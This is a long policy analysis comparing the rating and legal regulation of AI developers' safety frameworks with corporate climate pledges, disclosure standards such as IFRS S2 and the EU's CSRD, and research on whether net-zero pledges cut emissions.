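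According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI's scale runs from 0% for a practice the framework doesn't mention to 100% for one the company has implemented in an exemplary way. But the raters read documents, so they can only credit implementation that a company has written about.

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was largest in governance, where this developer would score 75% and the median was 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median developer scored zero. Most developers could write better governance rules this year by borrowing from their competitors.

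Copying every other developer's best work would help much less with risk analysis, where it would earn a score of only 39%. All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed. These scores may be low partly because the science is immature. The companies' ranking and specific gaps are therefore probably more informative than the percentages, which depend on a demanding benchmark. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so some of these scores will be out of date.

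### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the latest listed on the institute's website, grades companies on safety frameworks and five other domains: risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It uses 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

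| Company | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 1.17 | 0.65 |
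| DeepSeek | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | Not rated | 0.33 |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, which took it across the boundary at 2.3, though one line of the institute's report still gives it a C+. xAI's drop was more substantial, at 0.52 points, and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The two editions aren't fully comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. In addition, for the first time xAI did not return the survey, so the panel had less evidence about it.

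The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It has very little information about some parts of safety. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the index doesn't grade this directly.

Some indicators also measure whether a company cooperates or agrees with the institute. The information-sharing domain includes whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The institute organised that statement, and a developer could reasonably reject it and still have an excellent safety framework. These are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they probably don't affect the overall ranking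 much, but the institute would do better to report them separately.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. A worried panel would presumably give every company lower grades, which affects the level of the grades more than the order, though the panel's concerns could still affect the order through the weights the experts choose. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that all the experts agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. Publishing the spread without names would help a lot. Alaga and colleagues had suggested going further by having graders meet to discuss their reasons and then revise their grades.

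Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. This objection is partly fair for indicators about how a company monitors the use of its models. But Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Releasing weights also doesn't explain why Mistral has published no full framework. A framework would be just as useful for an open model, and arguably more so, because a developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

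### Text or practice

Both raters put Anthropic first, but they differ on other companies. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. The institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, so scope explains little of this difference. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime, which may account for some of it. The rest probably comes from different people scoring similar material differently, which Berg and colleagues would call measurement.

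SaferAI scores the text of companies' frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's overall grade covers both text and practice. The framework counts for only a sixth of that grade. If Google DeepMind improved its framework from a C to an A and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by about a third of a point, just enough for a C+. The institute's framework grade is therefore a better guide to the quality of a company's framework than the overall grade is.

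Even the framework grade depends partly on other factors. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, but each received a D−, partly for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, scored only slightly higher, with a D.

Anthropic's framework grade also rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B− in July 2026, although the company had loosened its commitment to pause between the two ratings. One of the experts wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the experts also gave Anthropic credit for more detailed definitions and for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the average went up. When a company adds a lot of useful detail but weakens its most important promise, a single grade can hide the weakening. Raters could address this by capping the grade of any framework that lacks a firm commitment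 to halt.

### Who would act on an AI rating

Investors set up TPI and Climate Action 100+ largely for their own use. They can vote at annual meetings, file resolutions and threaten to sell their shares, but Hastreiter's results suggest that even this pressure had little effect on emissions in the first five years.

Investors in AI companies have less leverage. OpenAI and Mistral are private, so outside shareholders can't file resolutions at a public annual meeting. Founders control most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent. Investors competing for a place in a funding round are also unlikely to make their investment conditional on a better safety framework.

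Customers are another possible audience for the ratings, but the ratings don't cover what they most need to know. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A hospital buying an AI system mainly wants to know whether it will make mistakes with patients, and a developer's plans for managing biological weapons risks tell it little about that. Governments are better placed to use the ratings, because they are large customers and also have to worry about catastrophes. A government could refuse to buy from a developer with no published framework or a low framework grade.

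Employees and regulators may be the most important audiences for ratings. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose between employers, and some care a lot about safety. Regulators can use detailed ratings to find clauses that are too vague to enforce. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise as little as possible. Lower ratings for vague promises help counter that incentive.

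It is unclear whether a low grade has led any developer to change its framework. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now answer it. That shows some interest in the rating, but answering a survey is much easier than rewriting a policy, and Tegmark has an obvious stake in the index's success.

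Meta is the most plausible case of a developer improving its framework because of a grade. Its framework grade rose from a D+ to a C− between the two editions, and the panel credited it with publishing more detail on how it identifies and models threats. But the institute notes that Meta and four other developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta might well have made the same changes without being graded.

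Researchers can't repeat Hastreiter's study for AI because raters cover all the important developers, which leaves no comparison group. They could instead use SaferAI's 780 suggested improvements. If a developer adopted several unusual suggestions soon after SaferAI published them, and no law required the changes, the rating would be the most likely cause. Researchers could also check which suggestions developers adopted, because companies may respond to ratings with cheap changes that don't affect their main business, according to research Hastreiter cites. For example, an AI developer could raise its governance score by giving an existing executive a new title.

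## Disclosure standards and the move from pledge to legal duty

Raters can grade only what companies publish, and companies choose most of that themselves. A disclosure standard narrows that choice by setting out what a company should report and how. Once a government makes the standard mandatory, a company can't lawfully leave out required information that makes it look bad.

Climate disclosure laws create a duty to report, which is different from a duty to perform. A steelmaker required to publish its emissions complies by publishing an accurate figure, however high, whereas a cap would require it to keep its emissions under a limit. The newer AI laws also require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This is a duty to perform, but developers largely decide what it requires.

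### From a task force to IFRS S2

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Regulators worried that investors couldn't tell which companies stood to lose money from climate change, or from policies to stop it. In 2017 the task force published voluntary recommendations for companies under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

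The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned the recommendations into a formal standard, *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023). The board belongs to the IFRS Foundation, which also sets the accounting rules that most countries use. IFRS S2 has the same four headings and requires a company to disclose its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, normally measured using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. If the company has a climate target, it must also disclose the base year, any interim targets, which gases and scopes the target covers, and how it plans to meet the target. In later years it must report progress on those plans.

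Harrow Ceramics, the invented tile maker with a 5% interim target, would have to report emissions of about a million tonnes and state that its target covers only its own operations, which produce half of that total. It would also have to disclose how it plans to use carbon credits. An investor could work out in a few minutes how little Harrow had promised. But Harrow would comply fully with the standard, and would still comply if it dropped the target and reported that it had none.

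The IFRS Foundation staff paper *Climate-related targets* (2026) confirms that a company need not have a target or manage one in any particular way. But in the staff's view, a company can't avoid disclosing a plan to cut emissions by calling it a "commitment" or an "objective" instead of a target. The ISSB's chair, Emmanuel Faber, likewise said of transition plans that the board would focus on information about the plans companies have and would not require companies to make them, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors.

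The standard is also meant for investors, so a company has to report only the climate risks and opportunities that could affect its own finances, an approach called financial materiality. A company's damage to the climate counts only to the extent that it may eventually cost the company money. The EU instead uses double materiality, under which companies must also report their effects on people and the environment.

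### Adopted, altered and delayed

The ISSB's standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards by 22 July 2026, up from 21 on 1 January, and another 11 that planned to. The IFRS Foundation (2025) had reported 36 in June 2025, but it included jurisdictions that were still finalising their rules. The IFRS Foundation's *Jurisdictional Adopters Working Group* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 meeting, gives more than 45 on a similarly broad definition.

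Adoption can be voluntary or mandatory, so these totals show little about what companies must do. Some governments have softened the rules. In June 2026 Brazil's securities regulator replaced a mandatory requirement with "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from the standard if it gives its reasons. British regulators had proposed mandatory climate disclosure for listed companies, but Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) reports that every obligation in the final rules, which apply to financial years from January 2027, is comply or explain.

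Other countries have delayed making the standards mandatory. Nigeria adopted them unchanged, but its regulator moved the start of mandatory reporting from 2027 to 2028, as Oyerinde and Olatubosun explain in *Fourteen Months to Go* (2026). New Zealand has required climate reports under its own standard since 2023 and now proposes a standard based on IFRS S2 that would not become mandatory until 2033.

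TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) describes how regulators have also changed the ISSB standards. Jordan requires the climate disclosures and makes the rest optional, and Australia removed the references to industry-specific climate metrics. A few changes make the rules stricter. Mexico requires outside assurance, which the ISSB doesn't, and China has added double materiality. South Korea lowered the asset threshold for companies that must start reporting in 2028 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion, citing the effect of war in the Middle East on energy prices.

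The ISSB aimed to create a global baseline that would let investors compare companies across borders. It has probably achieved a useful common vocabulary, but investors still have to check which version of the standards a company used and whether it had to report at all.

### The European cutback

The EU went further than any other jurisdiction in requiring disclosure, but it has also retreated the most. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) entered into force in January 2023. According to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*, it required companies to report against well over 1,000 data points, phased in between 2024 and 2028. In February 2025, when only the first group of companies was reporting, the European Commission proposed scaling the directive back.

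The amended directive took effect on 18 March 2026. A company must now report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting* reports that this removes about 90% of companies from scope. For those that remain, the revised standards contain over 60% fewer mandatory data points, according to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026). The new scope and standards generally apply from the 2027 financial year.

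Large companies account for most reported emissions, so exempting 90% of companies from reporting removes less than 90% of the information. But the EU also limited what a reporting company can ask of suppliers with up to 1,000 employees, and companies need suppliers' data to calculate scope 3 emissions. Some will have to rely more on industry averages, which don't change when a particular supplier cuts its emissions.

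The same reform repealed a much stronger rule before any company had to obey it. In 2024 the EU had passed a second directive, on due diligence, that would have required very large companies to "adopt and put into effect" a climate plan aligned with the 1.5°C goal. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) explains that the final text removes this duty, but that companies covered by the CSRD must still report on a transition plan if they have one.

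### California's climate laws

California passed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 covers companies that do business in the state and have revenues above $1 billion. They must start reporting scope 1 and 2 emissions by 10 November 2026 and scope 3 emissions in 2027. SB 261 covers companies with revenues above $500 million, which were to report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, starting by January 2026. A federal appeals court stopped the state from enforcing SB 261 while it considers a challenge from business groups, who argue that the law unconstitutionally compels companies to speak. The injunction was still in place when S&P Global reviewed the law in August 2026, though companies could publish the reports voluntarily.

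The federal Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, but lawsuits kept it from taking effect, and in May 2026 the commission proposed to rescind it. SB 253 is therefore the closest the United States has to a general emissions disclosure law for large companies. Neither Californian law requires a company to set a target or cut its emissions.

### Whether disclosure lowers emissions

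Companies might still cut emissions because they have to publish them. *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Britain, where listed companies have had to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. It compared these companies' industrial sites with those of other European companies, before and after the rule. All the sites were in the EU's carbon market and already had to report verified emissions to regulators, so a fall in the figures couldn't simply come from companies changing how they counted.

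Emissions at the affected companies fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, without a significant change in profit margins. That is about two years of cuts at the 4.2% annual rate that the SBTi long required. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so researchers have to separate its effect from the disclosure rule's.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found a similar response in the United States. Since 2010, industrial sites there that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. The paper found that power plants above the threshold cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% compared with plants below it. But owners with plants on both sides of the threshold shifted emissions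 towards the plants that didn't have to report, so the fall at the reporting plants overstates the rule's effect on total emissions.

Mandatory disclosure seems to lower emissions modestly, at least when it yields comparable figures for specific sites. The two studies examined disclosure of actual emissions, so they can't show whether requiring a company to disclose its target helps it reach that target.

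### Hale's conveyor belt

Hale argues that voluntary standards can become the basis of law. He calls the process a "conveyor belt" and describes it more fully in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Net-Zero Governance Conveyor Belt*. It begins with voluntary bodies such as the SBTi, which experiment to find out what demanding rules can look like in practice. Campaigns such as Race to Zero then combine the best of these rules into common criteria and reject weak schemes. Next, international standard-setters write versions that many countries can accept. Finally, governments put them into law, often with the support of companies that already comply and want their competitors to face the same costs. The voluntary bodies revise their rules in response to problems that come up along the way.

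Hale's main example is disclosure. In 2000 a small non-profit, now called CDP, began asking companies to report their emissions voluntarily. Regulators later set up the TCFD, and countries then started to make its recommendations compulsory. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol followed a similar path. Two non-profits wrote it, and companies in any country that mandates IFRS S2 now generally have to use it.

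Voluntary standards have become law since his February 2023 memo, but later and in fewer places than he suggested, and governments have withdrawn some of the requirements. He listed South Korea as making disclosure mandatory in 2025, but the date is now 2028. He expected the EU's rules to start in 2023, but the EU has since excluded most of the companies they were to cover. He noted that the proposed American rule would bring in another 24% of the world's economy, but that rule never took effect.

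Hale anticipated some of this. He points out that a company can ignore a voluntary rule it dislikes but has a strong incentive to block or weaken a binding one, so law may on average be less demanding than the best voluntary standards. Laws also depend on who holds power, and politicians in the United States were already attacking climate alliances. He adds that the conveyor belt from voluntary standards to law works badly when voluntary schemes compete, because regulators then don't know which one to adopt.

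Governments also seem to have been much readier to adopt the reporting parts of voluntary climate schemes than the parts that require performance, a limit his account doesn't emphasise. In 2022 the American government proposed requiring its largest contractors to set targets through the SBTi, which would have given validation legal force. It withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The EU dropped its requirement for climate plans a year later. Governments do force companies to cut emissions, for example through carbon prices and efficiency rules, but these laws mostly don't hold a company to its own pledge.

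The courts might have created a legal duty to meet emissions targets. The Kleinman Center report cites a 2021 ruling in which a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions faster, drawing partly on material from the voluntary Race to Zero campaign. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found that the court could not set a specific percentage.

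### Voluntary action as a substitute for law

Critics of voluntary schemes think they mostly delay regulation or replace it. Legislators have limited time, and an industry that has published principles seems to need a law less urgently. Hale accepts that this happens when companies oppose what regulators want. His example is an oil industry initiative on carbon storage and gas flaring, which the industry has often cited as proof that it can handle the transition without regulation.

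In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used survey experiments with American citizens, activists and officials and found that voluntary reforms by companies can reduce demand for government regulation. Survey answers are weaker evidence than votes on real bills, but this is the effect an industry would want from a voluntary scheme launched to avoid a law.

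In climate disclosure, voluntary schemes have mostly not displaced law, contrary to critics' predictions. Companies reported voluntarily for years, and many governments then made reporting compulsory, basing their requirements on the voluntary rules. It is harder to judge whether net-zero pledges displaced laws that would have forced deeper emissions cuts, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the pledges. Voluntary schemes may help legislators write reporting rules while also making it easier for them not to go further, in which case both sides would be partly right.

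### Liability for the pledge itself

A company can also face legal consequences for its pledge even where no disclosure law applies, because most countries ban misleading advertising. In October 2025 a Paris court ruled against the French oil company TotalEnergies over statements on the website of its French gas and electricity business, including its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. The court found that customers could have concluded that the company was moving away from fossil fuels when it was still expanding its oil and gas business. It ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements within a month or pay €10,000 a day, and to pay €8,000 to each of three campaign groups that had sued.

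The ruling didn't require TotalEnergies to keep its pledge or change its investments. The company could comply by advertising less. This kind of liability deters false claims, but it can also deter true and useful ones, because a company can avoid the risk by publishing no target.

Regulators have noticed the same problem with mandatory disclosure. Under IFRS S2, companies describe plans that stretch decades ahead, and lawyers will often advise them to keep the descriptions as general as possible. At the July 2026 meeting of the IFRS Foundation's working group, officials from adopting countries discussed "safe harbours", which protect a company from lawsuits over forward-looking statements made in good faith. A safe harbour can encourage companies to be specific, but it also partly protects companies that were merely optimistic.

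### What AI developers must publish

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, implement, and comply with their safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the developer sets and tests its thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects the weights of unreleased models, and manages the risks from its own internal use. The Seoul commitments had left the last item largely to developers' discretion.

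A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about how well the developer is following its framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, legislators rewrote it to match California's SB 53 closely, including developers' duty to follow their safety frameworks. The RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

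Both states considered stricter laws. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar provision. The laws in both states therefore hold developers to standards they wrote themselves, without setting a general limit on danger.

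The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. This is a duty to perform, although a very general one. The code of practice sets out one way of meeting it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories must implement their frameworks and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. They give the full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary if needed to manage the risks.

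The White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026 creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) describes the accord as legally unenforceable and quotes the president calling it "morally binding".

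| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | None |
| Public framework | Required | Required | Summary, where needed | Not among the reported terms |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories | No legal duty |
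| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | None |

The state laws illustrate Hale's conveyor belt. Developers wrote frameworks, governments gathered similar commitments in Seoul, and legislators then made the frameworks compulsory in much the same vocabulary. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Hale expects companies that already meet a standard to support making it compulsory.

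The accord could be an early stage of the same process, with a federal law to follow, or it could be a substitute for one, as critics argue. The critics will have a strong case if companies or officials cite the accord as a reason not to legislate when Congress next considers a bill on frontier AI.

### How the duty can reward vague promises

The incentive to promise less under a law like SB 53 is easiest to see with two invented developers. Kestrel and Wren publish these commitments:

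> Kestrel: We will not release a model that scores above 20% on our pathogen test until an outside team has tried for 200 hours to bypass its safeguards and failed.

> Wren: We will apply appropriate safeguards to any model that we judge to pose a significant risk.

Each developer has a model that scores 24%, and each releases it even though an outside team got past the safeguards after 150 hours. California's attorney general could prove Kestrel's violation with two numbers. To act against Wren, the state would have to show that Wren's stated judgement was not its real one, or that its safeguards were not "appropriate", a term its framework never defines. The two releases are equally dangerous, but only Kestrel, which has the better framework, is clearly open to enforcement.

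An early dispute over SB 53 illustrates how ambiguous wording can make a company's compliance easier to defend. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for at the "High" level of cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

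The fine should not frighten a large developer. Even a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and delaying a major launch by a week would usually cost far more. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would do more damage, because it could hurt the company with customers, employees and judges in other lawsuits. Lawyers will try to prevent such a finding, and the easiest way is to edit the framework before the company breaks it.

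Developers also have some reasons to avoid vagueness. Raters mark down vague frameworks, and SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds, so the attorney general could argue that Wren hasn't described one. But that argument might fail, because the law requires a developer to say how it approaches each subject without setting a minimum level of detail. A developer that replaces a precise promise with a vague one must also publish its reasons, which at least makes the change visible.

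Legislators could do more by setting minimum content, for example by requiring developers to name the test they will use for each threshold and the result that triggers action. A safe harbour like those securities regulators are discussing would also help if it covered only developers that make measurable commitments and promptly report any failure to meet them. Kestrel would then have some protection for making precise commitments, provided it had admitted the breach, and Wren would have none. The safe harbour would have to exclude deliberate violations, or Kestrel could release its model, report the breach the same day and still be protected.

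### Speed and substance

AI developers' promises became legal duties much faster than companies' climate promises did. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and SB 53 took effect 28 months later. Britain, among the first countries to make TCFD reporting compulsory for large companies, did so in April 2022, almost five years after the recommendations. The gap is more than two decades if measured from CDP's first requests to companies.

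Part of the difference is that the AI laws were easy to pass. They cover a handful of companies, most of which had already written the required document, whereas climate disclosure rules cover thousands of companies that have to collect data from their suppliers. So far, only two American states and the EU have such AI laws, while at least 35 jurisdictions have adopted the ISSB's standards in some form. The AI laws' lead may not last, since the free speech argument that has delayed SB 261 could also succeed against SB 53.

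The AI laws go further than climate law in one respect. Hardly any government requires companies to set a net-zero target, or to meet one they have set. California requires large developers to have a safety framework and follow it, and New York will soon do the same.

But the state laws mainly require developers to have a framework and specify which subjects it must cover. Developers still decide how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold and how strong the safeguards must then be. An equivalent climate law would require every company to set an emissions target and meet it, but would let each company choose the percentage, so Harrow could keep its 5%. The EU has specified more of the content. Its code names four risks that every signatory must consider, and the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. But signatories still set their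 own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so much will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to reject criteria that are too loose.

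## Whether pledges change what companies do

Hardly any laws require companies to meet their climate targets, so a net-zero pledge matters mainly if the company changes its conduct after making it. Many companies with pledges have cut their emissions, but some would have done so anyway. A steelmaker that already has a climate team, an internal carbon price and a cleaner furnace on order gives up little by promising net zero. Dietz and Hastreiter found that better-prepared companies were more likely to make a pledge. Simply comparing companies with and without pledges will therefore overstate the effect of pledging, because some of the difference comes from this earlier preparation.

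### Separating the pledge from the company

Researchers mostly deal with this problem by combining matching with difference-in-differences, the method Hastreiter used to study Climate Action 100+. Suppose two of six cement makers, A and B, pledged net zero in 2021. The table shows each company's emissions, in thousands of tonnes, and how many of 13 climate management practices it had in 2020.

| Company | Pledge in 2021 | Practices in 2020 | Emissions in 2020 | Emissions in 2023 | Change |
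|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | 200 | 176 | −12% |
| B | Yes | 8 | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| C | No | 9 | 180 | 162 | −10% |
| D | No | 8 | 100 | 92 | −8% |
| E | No | 2 | 150 | 153 | +2% |
| F | No | 1 | 100 | 104 | +4% |

A and B cut their emissions by an average of 11%. Their pledges may not have caused all of this, since a construction slump or a jump in coal prices would have affected all six companies. Difference-in-differences removes these shared influences by subtracting the average change at companies without a pledge, which was a 3% cut. That leaves an apparent effect of 8 percentage points.

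But E and F are poor comparisons, because they had done almost nothing about climate change before 2021. Matching drops them and keeps C and D, which looked much like A and B in 2020. C and D cut their emissions by an average of 9% without a pledge, so the estimated effect shrinks to 2 percentage points.

Hundreds of companies are too many to match by hand on several characteristics, so researchers estimate how likely each company was to make a pledge, given characteristics such as its size, emissions and industry. They then pair each company that pledged with one that was about as likely to pledge but didn't.

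The remaining 2 points could still be misleading, because researchers can match companies only on what they can measure. If A's new chief executive cared a lot about climate change, that might have led her both to make the pledge and to close the oldest kiln, and she would have closed the kiln without the pledge. Researchers can partly check for this by looking at the years before the pledge. If A and B were already cutting faster than C and D in 2019, the pledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap that followed.

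### Emissions after a net-zero pledge

Dietz and Hastreiter applied this approach to net-zero pledges in April 2026. They set out three reasonable expectations. A company might make a pledge for show and change nothing. It might be sincere but wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy before spending. Or the pledge might focus managers' attention and lead to early emissions cuts. Psychologists have found that difficult goals often focus individuals and prompt them to act in a similar way. The first two expectations predict little change in the early years, so a finding of no early effect wouldn't show whether a company was insincere or waiting.

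The study used two sets of emissions data because each has serious weaknesses. The larger, from the commercial provider Trucost, covers about 1,600 companies from 2015 to 2023. It includes scopes 1 and 2 and suppliers' emissions, but not emissions from customers using the products. Trucost estimates the figures for companies that don't report. The smaller set is the Transition Pathway Initiative's carbon intensity data for about 200 of the largest companies in the most polluting industries, up to 2022. It includes emissions from customers using the products where these matter most.

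For the larger set, Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies on market value, total emissions, emissions relative to revenue, climate management, region and type of industry. Before matching, companies that made pledges averaged 1.84 on a management score and the others averaged 1.21. After matching, the averages were 1.75 and 1.73. Because companies made their pledges in different years, they also compared each year's group with companies that hadn't yet made one. For example, they could compare a company that pledged in 2020 with one that pledged in 2023, but only until 2023.

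In the larger dataset, emissions at companies with pledges and at matched companies without them moved together before the pledges. Afterwards, emissions tended to fall slightly more at the companies with pledges, particularly total emissions two to three years later. But the 95% confidence intervals for the difference included zero in every year, so the data are consistent with a modest reduction or with none.

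The estimates are this uncertain because companies' emissions change so much for other reasons. From 2019 to 2023, emissions in the larger dataset fell by about 7% on average, but one standard deviation either side of that average spanned a 47% fall to a 66% rise. The matched sample had 906 companies. If half of them had made pledges, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7.5 percentage points. Even if pledges doubled the average cut from 7% to 14%, the effect could easily go undetected.

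The smaller dataset suggests a larger fall in emissions per unit of output, but there is good reason to doubt that pledges caused it. The dataset had too few companies for matching. The effect was also statistically clear only for companies that made pledges in 2021 and 2022, and the data stop in 2022. A steelmaker, for example, can hardly have replaced its furnaces by then, so these companies were more likely already making cuts before they pledged. Companies that made pledges in 2019 and 2020 had more time to act, yet showed no clear effect.

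The more ambitious pledges, which covered scope 3 emissions, did better in the estimates, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

### Management practices that improved before the pledge

Companies can change how they are run faster than they can rebuild a factory, so Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at the 13 management practices, using data on about 1,400 companies from 2019 to 2023. By a simple count of practices, companies that made pledges seemed if anything to fall behind the comparison group. This was mainly because companies without pledges were catching up on basics that most companies with pledges already had in place, such as publishing a climate policy and disclosing scope 1 and 2 emissions.

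A second score gave more weight to rarer practices. The weight for each practice was log((N + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of companies in the sample and n is the number that have the practice. If 1,260 of 1,400 companies publish a climate policy, that practice gets a weight of 0.11. If 140 have an internal carbon price, that practice gets a weight of 2.30, about 22 times as much.

On this weighted score, companies that made pledges improved more than similar companies, and the gap widened over time. The gains were mostly in strategy, which includes testing business plans against climate scenarios and putting a price on carbon in internal decisions. But the improvement began the year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused all of it. The companies may have been preparing for the announcement, or something else may have led them both to improve and to make the pledge.

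The early improvement came mostly from companies that pledged in 2021, and later groups showed no clear sign of it, which makes the result look somewhat better for pledges. However, the best evidence that pledges improve management comes from companies that pledged in 2020, which had the largest gains. This evidence is also the hardest to test, because the management data start only in 2019 and leave no earlier trend to check.

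Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that pledges are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". They argue that a pledge often formalises or locks in changes the company has already begun. The evidence against rapid transformation is fairly strong, but the evidence against pure symbolism is weaker because it depends on emissions estimates whose ranges include zero and on management improvements that partly preceded the pledges. The averages may also hide large differences between companies, since some may have changed course because of a pledge while many others did nothing.

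### Validated targets

A validated target ought to do more than an ordinary pledge. The SBTi's own progress report found that companies with validated targets cut their emissions more than others between 2015 and 2021, but that comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that companies already likely to cut emissions were the ones that sought validation. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) used matching and difference-in-differences on more than 700 companies worldwide.

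In one study, a small group of early adopters improved their carbon performance four to five years after adopting a validated target. The effect was not consistently clear across all companies with such targets. Most of these companies adopted them in 2020 or 2021, so the early adopters may be the only ones that had enough time to improve. They may also be unusual, since companies that volunteered for outside checks before this was common were probably keener than most to cut emissions.

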